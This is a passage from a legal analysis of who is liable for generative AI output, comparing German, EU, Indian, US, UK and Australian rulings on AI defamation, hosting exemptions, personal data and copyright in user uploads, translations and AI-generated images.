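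Others compare chatbots to search engines. The Act defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", which could include a paragraph written by AI. The law firm Grünecker defends a version of this view in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It points out that search engines have always selected and arranged other people's information automatically, and doubts that putting the result into sentences should make the company its author. It also warns that companies would suppress too much if they were liable for every generated sentence. Grünecker cites an EU code of practice on labelling AI content, which does not treat an AI company as the author of everything its models produce. The code is weak support, because it deals with transparency and does not need to settle who is liable for libel.

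Even if a chatbot is a search engine, it does not automatically qualify for an exemption. Articles 4 to 6 contain no separate rule for search engines, and according to the preamble, search engines benefit only to the extent that their service amounts to carrying, caching or hosting. The comparison with a search engine is least convincing for an upload, because a model that summarises a user's papers may not search the web. The model looks more like a host in that case, since the user provided the papers, but the dispute is about a sentence that the papers do not contain.

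### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

The ruling that Schneier and Sanders support is LG München I (2026), a May 28 judgment by one of Munich's two regional courts. Two related publishing companies had sued Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview that followed began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious practices and subscription traps, and included advice not to pay unjustified bills.

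The AI had confused the publishers with other businesses. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publishers. They complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, searches produced a different overview, which included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

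German law distinguishes between someone whose own conduct interferes with another's rights and someone who contributes to a third party's interference. A claimant who only wants the interference to stop does not have to prove fault in either case. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had placed search engines in the second group. It held that they had to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation, because they could not check the whole web and people could not use the internet without them.

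The Munich court held that Google was directly responsible for the overviews. The AI had answered the question in its own words, organised the answer under its own headings and added advice. The court gave most weight to the overviews' inclusion of accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google could also check an overview against its source pages, which a search engine cannot do for a stranger's website. The court added that people do not need AI summaries to use the internet.

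Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can be defamatory even if the full article would correct it. It also noted that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never accused them of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the court reasoned, nobody would be liable for a false accusation that takes some investigation to disprove.

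For these reasons, the court held that Google could not rely on Article 6. It based that result on German rules for deciding whose statement the overview was, and spent only a sentence on the article. An appeal court could accept those rules and still want a fuller analysis of EU law. Because the publishers had complained, the judges did not decide whether a company's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains.

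The court issued an interim injunction barring Google from repeating the listed allegations in the form they took in the overviews. For each breach, Google could face a fine of up to €250,000 or the detention of its managers. The court awarded no damages and refused a few of the publishers' requests. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), replacing the text was not enough because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and its algorithms could produce the same claims again. Google told The Decoder that the decision was not final. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that the company said it would appeal.

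A court can order even an exempt host to stop an infringement, so Article 6 would not have protected Google from an injunction. Because the overview was treated as Google's own statement, the publishers no longer had to show an obvious violation. That treatment would matter more in a claim for damages, which the exemption can defeat. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds that the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was unusual.

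### Berlin and Hamburg

Four days later, in LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin court took a different view of the same product. A perfume company had objected that Google's AI answers named its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations. The court held that Google had not used the trade marks in its own commercial communication. It reasoned that a reasonably attentive user would see the answers as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write content of its own. It also found that Google did not steer what the answers said, because their content depended on what other people had published.

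The law firm SKW Schwarz argues in its *KI Flash* (2026) that the two decisions are compatible. The Berlin answers stayed close to the linked pages, while the Munich overviews went beyond them. The legal questions also differed, since one case concerned the use of a trade mark and the other a false statement. LG Berlin II did not rule on the Digital Services Act, and the perfume company had expressly chosen not to argue that Google had failed to act on a complaint.

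This explains the different results, but the courts also disagreed about Google's control. The Munich judges thought that only Google could influence what its AI produced, while the Berlin judges thought that Google did not direct it. The Berlin court's picture of the user also depends on the answers reflecting their sources. The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi in which 56 percent of the correct answers in Google's overviews lacked support in the pages they linked to. The Munich ruling is the better guide for the report request because the model added an accusation that was not in its source.

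A Hamburg court had reached a similar result with much less reasoning. On August 6, 2025, the account of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the claim that a large share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. In LG Hamburg (2025), the court issued an interim injunction against xAI on September 23 without a hearing. xAI had been free to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true.

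The Hamburg judges held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on an account it ran, even though an AI had written them. If anything, they reasoned, users would take the statements more seriously because Grok described its answers as based on facts. The court did not discuss Article 6 and heard no opposing argument, so its order carries less weight than the Munich judgment. The order also concerned a public post, and a provider that returns a summary privately to one clerk has not presented it to the world in the same way. The Munich court's reasoning about who composed the text would still apply to that provider.

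Another Munich judgment, *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that its model reproduced in answer to simple prompts, but that was a copyright case.

### Russmedia and personal data

Even a company that clearly hosts other people's content may be responsible for personal data in it. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which ran the site, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. According to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*, a Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because it considered the site only a host.

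On December 2, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how personal data are used. A user had written the advertisement, but Russmedia made it available online for its own commercial purposes, and its terms gave it broad rights to copy, change and pass on what users posted. The Court held that such an operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person the data are about or has that person's explicit consent, and refuse to publish otherwise.

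Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties. The exemption limits liability for other people's illegal content, whereas a controller is responsible for its own use of personal data. The case arose under the older E-Commerce Directive, but Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the ruling as also applying to the exemptions in the Digital Services Act. Article 2 of the Act supports that reading because it leaves EU data protection law unaffected.

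Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. An article on LexBlog urges caution because the case involved sensitive data, a severe breach of privacy and an operator that the Court considered a controller. A hosted model that returns a picture to one user does not publish it, and its provider may have a different role under data protection law. Even on a narrow reading, a provider that is a controller for the colleague's photograph or the name in the report cannot defeat an affected person's data protection claim by showing that the user uploaded the file. The Munich publishers could not make such a claim, because EU data protection law protects people and not companies.

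### India: protection that depends on conduct

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects an intermediary from liability for third-party information. The protection applies if the intermediary only provides access to a communication system, or if it does not start the transmission, choose its receiver, or select or modify the information. In both cases, it must also follow the government's due-diligence rules. It loses the protection if it aids or induces an unlawful act, or if it fails to remove illegal material once it has actual knowledge. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court of India read actual knowledge to mean a court order or a government notification, so a complaint from an affected person is not enough under this provision.

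On January 2, 2026, India's IT ministry wrote to X about people using Grok to make sexualised images of women. It told the company to remove the unlawful images, review Grok's safeguards and report back within 72 hours, and warned that X could lose its Section 79 protection if it failed to comply. The ministry assumed that X had this protection, which was true for posts by X's users. To claim it for images that Grok generated, X would first have had to show that they were third-party information.

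India then amended its intermediary rules, effective February 20, 2026. The amended rules cover "synthetically generated information", meaning computer-created or computer-altered images, audio or video that appear real and convincingly depict a person or event. Routine editing and ordinary documents fall outside the definition. Plain text does too, so the definition does not cover the false summary in the report request.

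The photograph request falls within the rules if the picture looks real. A service that offers tools for making such content must take reasonable technical measures to stop users creating unlawful material, including intimate images of people who have not consented. It must label lawful synthetic content prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent data showing its origin. The amendment also gives services three hours, down from 36, to remove illegal content after a court order or government notification. They have two hours, down from 24, to act when someone complains of an intimate or artificially altered image of themselves.

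The Indian rules regulate image-generation companies as intermediaries, while the EU test tends to exclude them from that category. But the ministry cannot widen Section 79 by making rules under it, and the section protects only third-party information. So a provider that labels its images and meets every deadline could still have no protection for the picture its model made of the colleague.

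## Who makes the copy when a user uploads copyrighted work

Copyright gives the owner of a novel the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it, and a translation is a kind of adaptation. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes directly, unless an exception applies. In the United States, a direct infringer is liable even if it did not know it was infringing. A copyright owner who sues over the novel request therefore has good reason to argue that the provider made the copy, and the provider has good reason to argue that the user did.

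### The volitional-conduct test

American courts ask whose volitional conduct produced the copy. The test comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, had posted writings by the movement's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an online discussion group. His messages passed through Netcom, an internet access provider, whose computers automatically copied them and kept them for eleven days. The copyright owners sued Netcom as well as Erlich.

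The federal judge accepted that Netcom's computers had made copies, but held that Netcom had not infringed directly. He wrote that direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", and that Netcom had merely run a system that someone else used to make a copy. He compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it.

The judge's "volition" requirement concerns causation, though readers often mistake it for intent. A company that copies a photograph itself is a direct infringer even if it mistakenly believes it has a licence, but it may not be one when its machines copy at a customer's command, even if it suspects the customer of piracy. Suspicion matters for secondary liability, and the judge left that claim against Netcom for trial because the copyright owners had warned the company about Erlich.

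In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit said a claimant must prove that the company exercised control beyond the general running of its website, selected the material, or instigated the copying. Zillow, a property website, was not directly liable for most of the photographs its system displayed automatically, but it was liable for some that its staff had selected for a home-design feature.

### When the recorder moved to the operator's servers

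*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) is the closest American precedent for a hosted model. The cable company Cablevision planned a video recorder that would store recordings on its own servers instead of on a box in the customer's home. Customers would still press "record" on their remote controls, and the system would store a separate copy for each customer. Film studios and television channels sued before the launch, arguing that Cablevision would be making the copies.

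The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the customer made the copies. It saw no reason why moving the machine should change who operated it. An employee who runs a copier at a customer's request makes the copy, but when the customer commands a machine that responds automatically, the customer makes it. Cablevision chose which channels to carry, but not which programmes to record.

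The court left open a question that is important for AI, which is whether a company can contribute so much to a copy that it is directly liable even though someone else made the copy. It also held that a buffer holding each moment of the broadcast for 1.2 seconds was too short-lived to infringe. A provider could argue the same about some of the data a model handles briefly, but hardly about an uploaded book that the provider keeps in a log for 30 days.

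Aereo built its business around that decision. Without a licence from the broadcasters, it assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna in its own building, made a personal copy of the broadcast the subscriber chose, and streamed it a few seconds later. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Aereo itself publicly performed the programmes. Congress had amended the law in 1976 to cover cable companies that relayed broadcasts, and the majority thought Aereo closely resembled one. The ruling concerned performance, not copying. The majority added that a user's part in operating the equipment and choosing the content might matter for other kinds of service, and it expressly declined to rule on remote storage.

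The Australian telephone company Optus let subscribers record free television and watch it on their phones, sometimes only minutes behind the live broadcast. When football leagues sued, a judge held that the subscriber made each recording and could rely on an exception for private viewing. The Full Federal Court reversed that decision in *National Rugby League v. Singtel Optus* (2012). Optus had built and run a system that captured and stored the broadcasts, and the court considered that role too pervasive to ignore merely because it was automated. The court held that Optus had made the recordings, either alone or together with the subscriber, and that the exception did not cover a company that copied commercially for others.

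The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result through different reasoning in *VCAST v. RTI* (2017). VCAST's users picked a programme from Italian television, and the company captured the signal with its own antennas and recorded it in the user's cloud storage. EU countries may allow people to copy works for private use, and the Court accepted that somebody else may make the copy for them. But VCAST also gave its users access to the programmes, which required the broadcasters' permission.

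The source of the programme explains the results better than automation or the customer's choice does, because in all four services the customer chose the programme and a machine did the rest. Cablevision already had the right to carry the channels its customers recorded, while Aereo and VCAST captured broadcasts without permission. The user in the novel request bought the book and gave it to the provider, so the provider's position is closer to Cablevision's. *Optus* is the case that should concern providers, because the Australian court gave so much weight to the company's part in the copying itself.

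### From recording to generating

Unlike a recorder, which plays back the programme it recorded, a model generates text or images that nobody uploaded, and some of that expression may belong to a third party. It helps to establish whether the protected expression in the output came from the user's file or from the model's training before asking who initiated the copying.

The film studios suing the image generator Midjourney say the copied material came from training. A subscriber types a character's name, and the model generates the face, costume and other details. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, calling Midjourney a "vending machine" for unauthorised copies of their characters. Warner Bros. Discovery filed *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025) that September, claiming direct and secondary infringement over characters such as Superman and Bugs Bunny.

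The studios' main case is that Midjourney itself copies. If Midjourney blames its subscribers, the studios argue that it is still liable for the subscribers' infringement. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that this alternative claim relies on Midjourney's ability to keep works out of its training data and to control what subscribers ask for. According to the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), a court filing that sets out the parties' positions, Midjourney has since added a tool in which the subscriber starts with a picture and the model adds motion.

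A similar case against the Chinese company MiniMax has gone further. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. MiniMax* (2026) reports the studios' allegation that MiniMax's Hailuo AI returned costumes, backgrounds and accessories "beyond what was specified in the prompt". On May 22, 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026), he found that the studios had plausibly alleged both direct and secondary infringement. The studios still have to prove their allegations.

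Providers can cite *Cartoon Network* to argue that the user makes the copy. The model responds to commands automatically, no employee sees the prompt, and the user decides whether to ask for Superman or a bowl of fruit. In his dissent in *Aereo*, Justice Scalia contrasted a copy shop, whose customers choose what to copy, with a video-on-demand service, which chooses its own catalogue and so acts for itself. He thought Aereo was closer to the copy shop. But a developer that chose the training data looks more like the video service, at least for characters that its model learned in training, so even the test most favourable to Aereo may not help Midjourney.

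The copy-shop comparison works better for an upload, since the customer brings the book, but it is still imperfect because photocopiers don't translate. The human equivalent would be a shop whose staff translate the book at the counter, and under *Cartoon Network* the staff would be making that copy. The Second Circuit left open whether a model counts as the machine or as the staff. On the existing cases the machine is the better comparison, because the distinction depended on a human decision to make the particular copy, and no human at the provider makes that decision.

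### Song lyrics in Munich and stock photographs in London

European courts have been more willing to attribute the copying to the company that built and ran the model. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that the users had produced those outputs and were responsible for them. In November 2025, a Munich court rejected that argument in *GEMA v. OpenAI* because OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the models and operated them, while the prompts had contributed little beyond naming the song. The court also held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that a memorised text inside a model is a copy. OpenAI disputed the ruling, which was open to appeal.

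The judges' emphasis on simple prompts suggests a limit to the ruling. If a user pastes in an entire song and asks for it back, the user has supplied the lyrics, and the court's reasons for holding OpenAI responsible would be much weaker. *GEMA* is strong authority against a provider whose model reproduces a novel memorized in training, but weaker if the user uploaded the novel.

Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, written before the judgment, proposes a more lenient rule for German law. Because the AI system produces the output and the provider does not write it in the ordinary sense, the provider would be liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The provider of an application would normally have to act once a rights holder or a trusted third party had notified it of an infringement, and would have to monitor in advance only where the risk was high. Companies that supply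 a model to other businesses would not have to filter its output. This rule would spare providers from liability for errors they could not foresee. But relying on notice would work poorly when a user asks for a translation of a novel, because the publisher is unlikely to hear of a translation that one reader made in private.

A week before *GEMA*, the High Court in London took a different view of what a model contains in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim over training, which had taken place outside the United Kingdom, and its copyright claim over outputs. Getty still claimed that Stability had dealt in an "infringing copy" by bringing the model into the country. The judge held that an intangible thing such as a model can in principle be an infringing copy,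 but that this one was not, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. In December 2025, Getty got permission to appeal on that point.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark case, over early versions of the model that sometimes reproduced its watermark in generated images. Stability argued that users were responsible for what they generated, but the judge rejected this for Stability's own online services because users had not asked for a watermark and could not control whether one appeared. This reasoning fits *GEMA*, although the two courts disagreed about what is inside a model. In both cases, the company is responsible for a feature that came from the model's training and that the user did not supply.

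### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The EU Court of Justice is considering its first generative AI case, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over answers from its chatbot Gemini. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the example the publisher gave. One of the publisher's websites had reported that a Hungarian singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When someone asked Gemini to summarise the article, it added a 25-metre pool and an environmental dispute, neither of which the article mentioned.

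Like Company relies on a special EU right that protects press publishers against online copying, so a ruling would apply to novels only by analogy. Gemini had also searched the web in real time, whereas in the novel request the user supplies the text.

In his opinion of November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, would make copying depend on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, and on whether the answer only repeats facts or reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Rijo reports that Szpunar doubted whether the dolphin summary met the test. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, had understood the summary to be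 accurate, which would make it more of a substitute for the article. The invented pool may harm the publisher's reputation, but it is not copied from anything the publisher wrote.

Szpunar also proposed that a chatbot's provider be responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Under this test, a user's request for a particular article would not be enough to make the user solely responsible. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they adopt it, a provider's precautions will matter in Europe, though they are irrelevant under the American volition test.

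### Secondary liability after *Cox*

If the user made the copy, an American copyright owner can still claim that the provider is secondarily liable. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* has made one version of that claim, contributory infringement, much harder to prove. The owner must show that the provider "intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The owner can do this only by proving that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Resets Meaning of Contributory Liability in Copyright Cases* explains that a service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use. A general-purpose model has many such uses, so it does not meet that definition.

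All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two would not have adopted that test. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) reports that Justice Thomas wrote for seven, while Justice Jackson joined a separate opinion by Justice Sotomayor. According to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a note by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, Sotomayor wanted to keep the older rule on material contribution. Under that rule, a provider that knowingly went on translating pirated novels for the same customer would have faced a much greater risk of liability.

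AI companies began to use the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision within months. *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that Midjourney asked the court in July to reject the claim of contributory infringement, a strategy that had already worked for OpenAI. The studios replied that their complaints were full of allegations of intent and that Midjourney had ignored vicarious liability in its motion, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). In late August, Midjourney answered that nothing in the complaints amounted to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, as MLex reports in *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

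A provider is most likely to create that evidence against itself in its advertising. The law firm Offit Kurman says that MiniMax's promotional material featured clips of the studios' characters, and that the company sponsored tutorials on making videos of, for example, Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. By the same reasoning, a provider that offers to translate documents faces little risk under *Cox*, but the risk is considerable if it offers to translate current bestsellers.

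Vicarious liability, which depends on supervision and financial interest, is still available but also has limits. A provider can usually refuse a request or close an account, so the dispute is likely to be about financial interest. Before *Cox* reached the Supreme Court, the appeals court rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center. Many AI subscriptions work the same way. The studios have a better argument if famous characters attract customers to Midjourney. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* puts the company's 2024 revenue at about $300 million.

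Both kinds of secondary liability also require an infringement by a user, so if a reader's private translation is lawful, the provider cannot be secondarily liable for it. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) describes a case in which music publishers alleged that unidentified users might ask Claude for song lyrics. The judge dismissed their secondary claims because they had alleged only that users might infringe, but she let them amend their complaint, and the amended claims survived a second motion in October 2025.

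### Can the DMCA safe harbour cover output?

The DMCA's safe harbour for hosting covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user" of material on the service's system. To qualify, the service must register an agent to receive complaints, promptly remove infringing material once it knows about it, and have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The service loses protection if it can control the infringing activity and profits directly from it.

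An uploaded e-book that stays in the user's account fits those words well. Courts have read them broadly, protecting YouTube and the video site Veoh when they automatically converted users' videos into other formats and played them to the public. A provider could argue that translation is another automatic conversion, but a converted video is still the user's video, whereas the translated sentences are created on the provider's servers. Saving the translation in the chat history does not turn a claim about making it into a claim about storing it. The safe harbour for internet access providers does not cover translation either, since it requires them to pass material on without modifying its content.

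A provider should therefore assume that the safe harbour covers uploads but not output. The safe harbour matters less since *Cox*, because a provider faces fewer claims over its users' infringement. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie still expects most services to follow the DMCA's conditions for the extra protection.

### Deciding the novel request

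The table gives the likely result for each part of the request if the user keeps the output private and the provider does not advertise its service as a way to copy books. The predictions about translations and new chapters are the least certain.

| Part | User, US | Provider, US | User, EU | Provider, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Makes the copy, with a good fair-use argument | Probably not liable | Depends on national rules on private copying | Probably not liable for the stored file without knowledge |
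| Translation | Fair use uncertain; weaker if a licensed translation is on sale | Probably not liable, though no settled rule | Depends on the country | Real risk of direct liability |
| New chapter | Probably infringes if it takes protected characters, unless it is fair use | Probably not liable if they came only from the upload | Depends on the country and on the exception for pastiche | Real risk, higher if training supplied protected material |

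When a user uploads a book, the user makes the copy under *Netcom* and *Cartoon Network*, because the user chose the book and sent the file. American law allows fair use, which depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes and the effect on its market. Copying a purchased book for one's own reading does not deprive the author of a sale. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that even a company could scan printed books it had bought and keep the digital copies. However, the user may have broken the bookshop's licence terms, and removing copy protection from the file can be unlawful whatever the user does with the book afterwards.

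In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Austro-Mechana v. Strato* (2022) that the private-copying exception can cover copies in cloud storage. Countries set their own limits within that exception. Germany, for example, generally excludes copies of substantially whole books, and a publisher would cite that limit against someone who uploaded a complete novel. The provider can claim the hosting exemption for a file it stores for the user. For a file it processes and deletes at once, it can try to rely on a separate EU exception for temporary copies that form part of a technical process, but only if the copies are made for a lawful use.

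If the provider later trains a model on the upload, it makes a new copy for its own purposes. The user did not ask for that copy, so none of the arguments about who pressed the button apply.

Translating a book is a form of adaptation, which normally needs the author's consent, so an American user who has a whole book translated depends on fair use. That defense is weaker if the result replaces a licensed translation the user could have bought, and stronger if nobody has published the book in the user's language. The provider has the stronger argument that the user made the translation, because every scene and character came from the user's file, and after *Cox* it faces little risk of contributory liability. A court could still find that the provider, by composing several hundred pages of new sentences, contributed so much that it is directly liable, a possibility *Cartoon Network* left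 open.

European countries treat the user differently. German law generally lets people adapt a work in private and requires consent to publish or exploit the adaptation, though the limit on copying whole books may still apply to the process. The provider faces more legal risk than in the United States, since the company's own role matters under both *GEMA* and Szpunar's opinion, even when the user gives the command. Its best argument is that translating documents is an ordinary lawful service. A translator working for the publisher might upload the same file as the user, and the provider couldn't tell from the file which of them had permission. Under Szpunar's test, the dispute would then be over what precautions are adequate, and a provider that did nothing after repeated complaints about complete novels would have a weak case.

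Copyright does not protect a style or a general idea, so a new chapter that merely sounds like the author does not infringe, but one that continues the story with the same distinctive characters probably does. In *Salinger v. Colting* (2010), an American appeals court agreed that J. D. Salinger was likely to succeed against an unauthorised sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye*, although it sent the injunction back for reconsideration. Parody has a better claim to fair use than a straightforward sequel. EU law allows exceptions for caricature, parody and pastiche, and a user could argue that the chapter is pastiche.

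The infringing part of the chapter is what it takes from the book, so it matters less than it seems that the provider wrote nearly all the words. If everything taken from the book came from the upload, the provider's position is much the same as for the translation. If the chapter brings in a character who appears only in a later volume that the user never uploaded, the model must have got that character from somewhere else, most likely its training, and the provider is close to Midjourney's position. The provider's lawyers should compare the chapter with the uploaded file before they argue that the user supplied everything.

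Publishing the translation makes the user's legal position much worse in every country. A user who sells it or posts it online is distributing an adaptation without permission and can no longer rely on the exception for private copying. Any indemnity from the provider may shift the cost of a claim but does not make the copying lawful.

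## Grounds for a claim: false statements, defective products and personal data

A provider without a liability shield still wins if the affected person cannot prove a claim. Copyright law gives the owner of a novel a claim. The colleague in the photograph request and the person accused in the report request need other grounds, usually the law on false statements, careless conduct, defective products or personal data.

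| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Possible defendants | What usually defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false, damaging statement about the claimant that reached someone else; in the US, also fault | Anyone who published or repeated it | Nobody believed it, no evidence of carelessness, or no loss |
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, and harm that resulted from it | Developer, provider, deployer or user | The harm is only to reputation or finances, or a third party's misuse caused it |
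| Defective product | A defect that caused injury or damaged property | The product's maker, sometimes an importer or seller | The law does not cover the loss, or the complaint is about information and not design |
| Data protection (EU) | Unlawful use of personal data; for compensation, also damage | The controller, and sometimes the processor | The claimant sues the wrong company or cannot prove damage |

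### What a defamation claim requires

In defamation law, a statement is published once it reaches one person other than the person it describes, so a summary returned to a single clerk counts as published. If people ask a chatbot about themselves and nobody else sees the answer, they have no defamation claim.

In United States defamation law, the fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. A private person generally has to prove negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, even if the defendant felt no spite.

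Company employees typically don't see an AI output before the user does, so the claimant has to find fault in what people at the company did earlier, such as how they tested the model, or in what they failed to do after a complaint.

### Why Walters lost to OpenAI

In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link to the document instead, it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the foundation. Riehl found within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

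*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes much of the decision, which rests on three independent grounds. The first is that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and was asking about a lawsuit more recent than ChatGPT's data.

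Walters had argued that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool, and that people expect research tools to be factual (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). AEI, an American think tank, welcomes the result as an incentive for companies to disclose their products' faults. Goldman thinks that if disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, lawsuits of this kind will fail. The ruling does not go that far, because Riehl had specific reasons for doubt besides the disclaimers. LG München I, the Munich court that ruled against Google's AI Overviews, was less receptive to a similar argument. It noted that the overviews themselves carried no warning of unreliability and would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

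The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that releasing a model known to invent things was itself negligent, but Cason replied that that standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. She also held that Walters was a public figure and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. Walters did not rebut the evidence of OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading.

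Walters also conceded that he had suffered no damage, and the ABA Journal reports that he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction or retraction. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to reveal much about stronger ones. It is most useful for showing what evidence a claimant needs.

### Starbuck, Wolf River and the importance of a complaint

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court considered 22 statements that Google's AI products had allegedly made about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, between August and October 2025. They included false reports that he had been convicted of assault and of violating a restraining order. Starbuck had complained before he sued. Google did not contend that any of the statements was true.

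Starbuck had written to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before the first of those statements, and Google's legal department had received the letters. He had also complained publicly in 2023 about Bard, Gemini's predecessor. On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. She reasoned that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI, who might then have done nothing. If so, the letters could be evidence of actual malice.

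Starbuck will eventually have to prove what particular people at Google knew, because actual malice must be "brought home" to the individuals responsible for a publication. It is unclear who those individuals are when a model writes the text. Adams would not rule out that a legal department had a part in policing it.

Google relied on *Walters* and on its disclaimers. Adams answered that the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, whereas she did not yet know what warnings Google had shown or to whom. She added that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

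The ruling is weak authority on whether AI companies are liable for defamation. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether success is possible, a lower standard than federal courts apply, and Google had assumed for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory. Some of the allegations also look doubtful. Google's AI produced both Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements about him and the supposed admission that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams let both stand for now. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck had earlier dropped a similar case against Meta.

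Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has the evidence of loss that Walters lacked. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued Wolf River. The company sued Google in March 2025. One customer had allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claims were false.

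Wolf River estimates its losses at $110 million to $210 million. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), written by a law professor for The Volokh Conspiracy, describes Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to particular lost customers. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. He did not rule on whether Google had defamed anyone.

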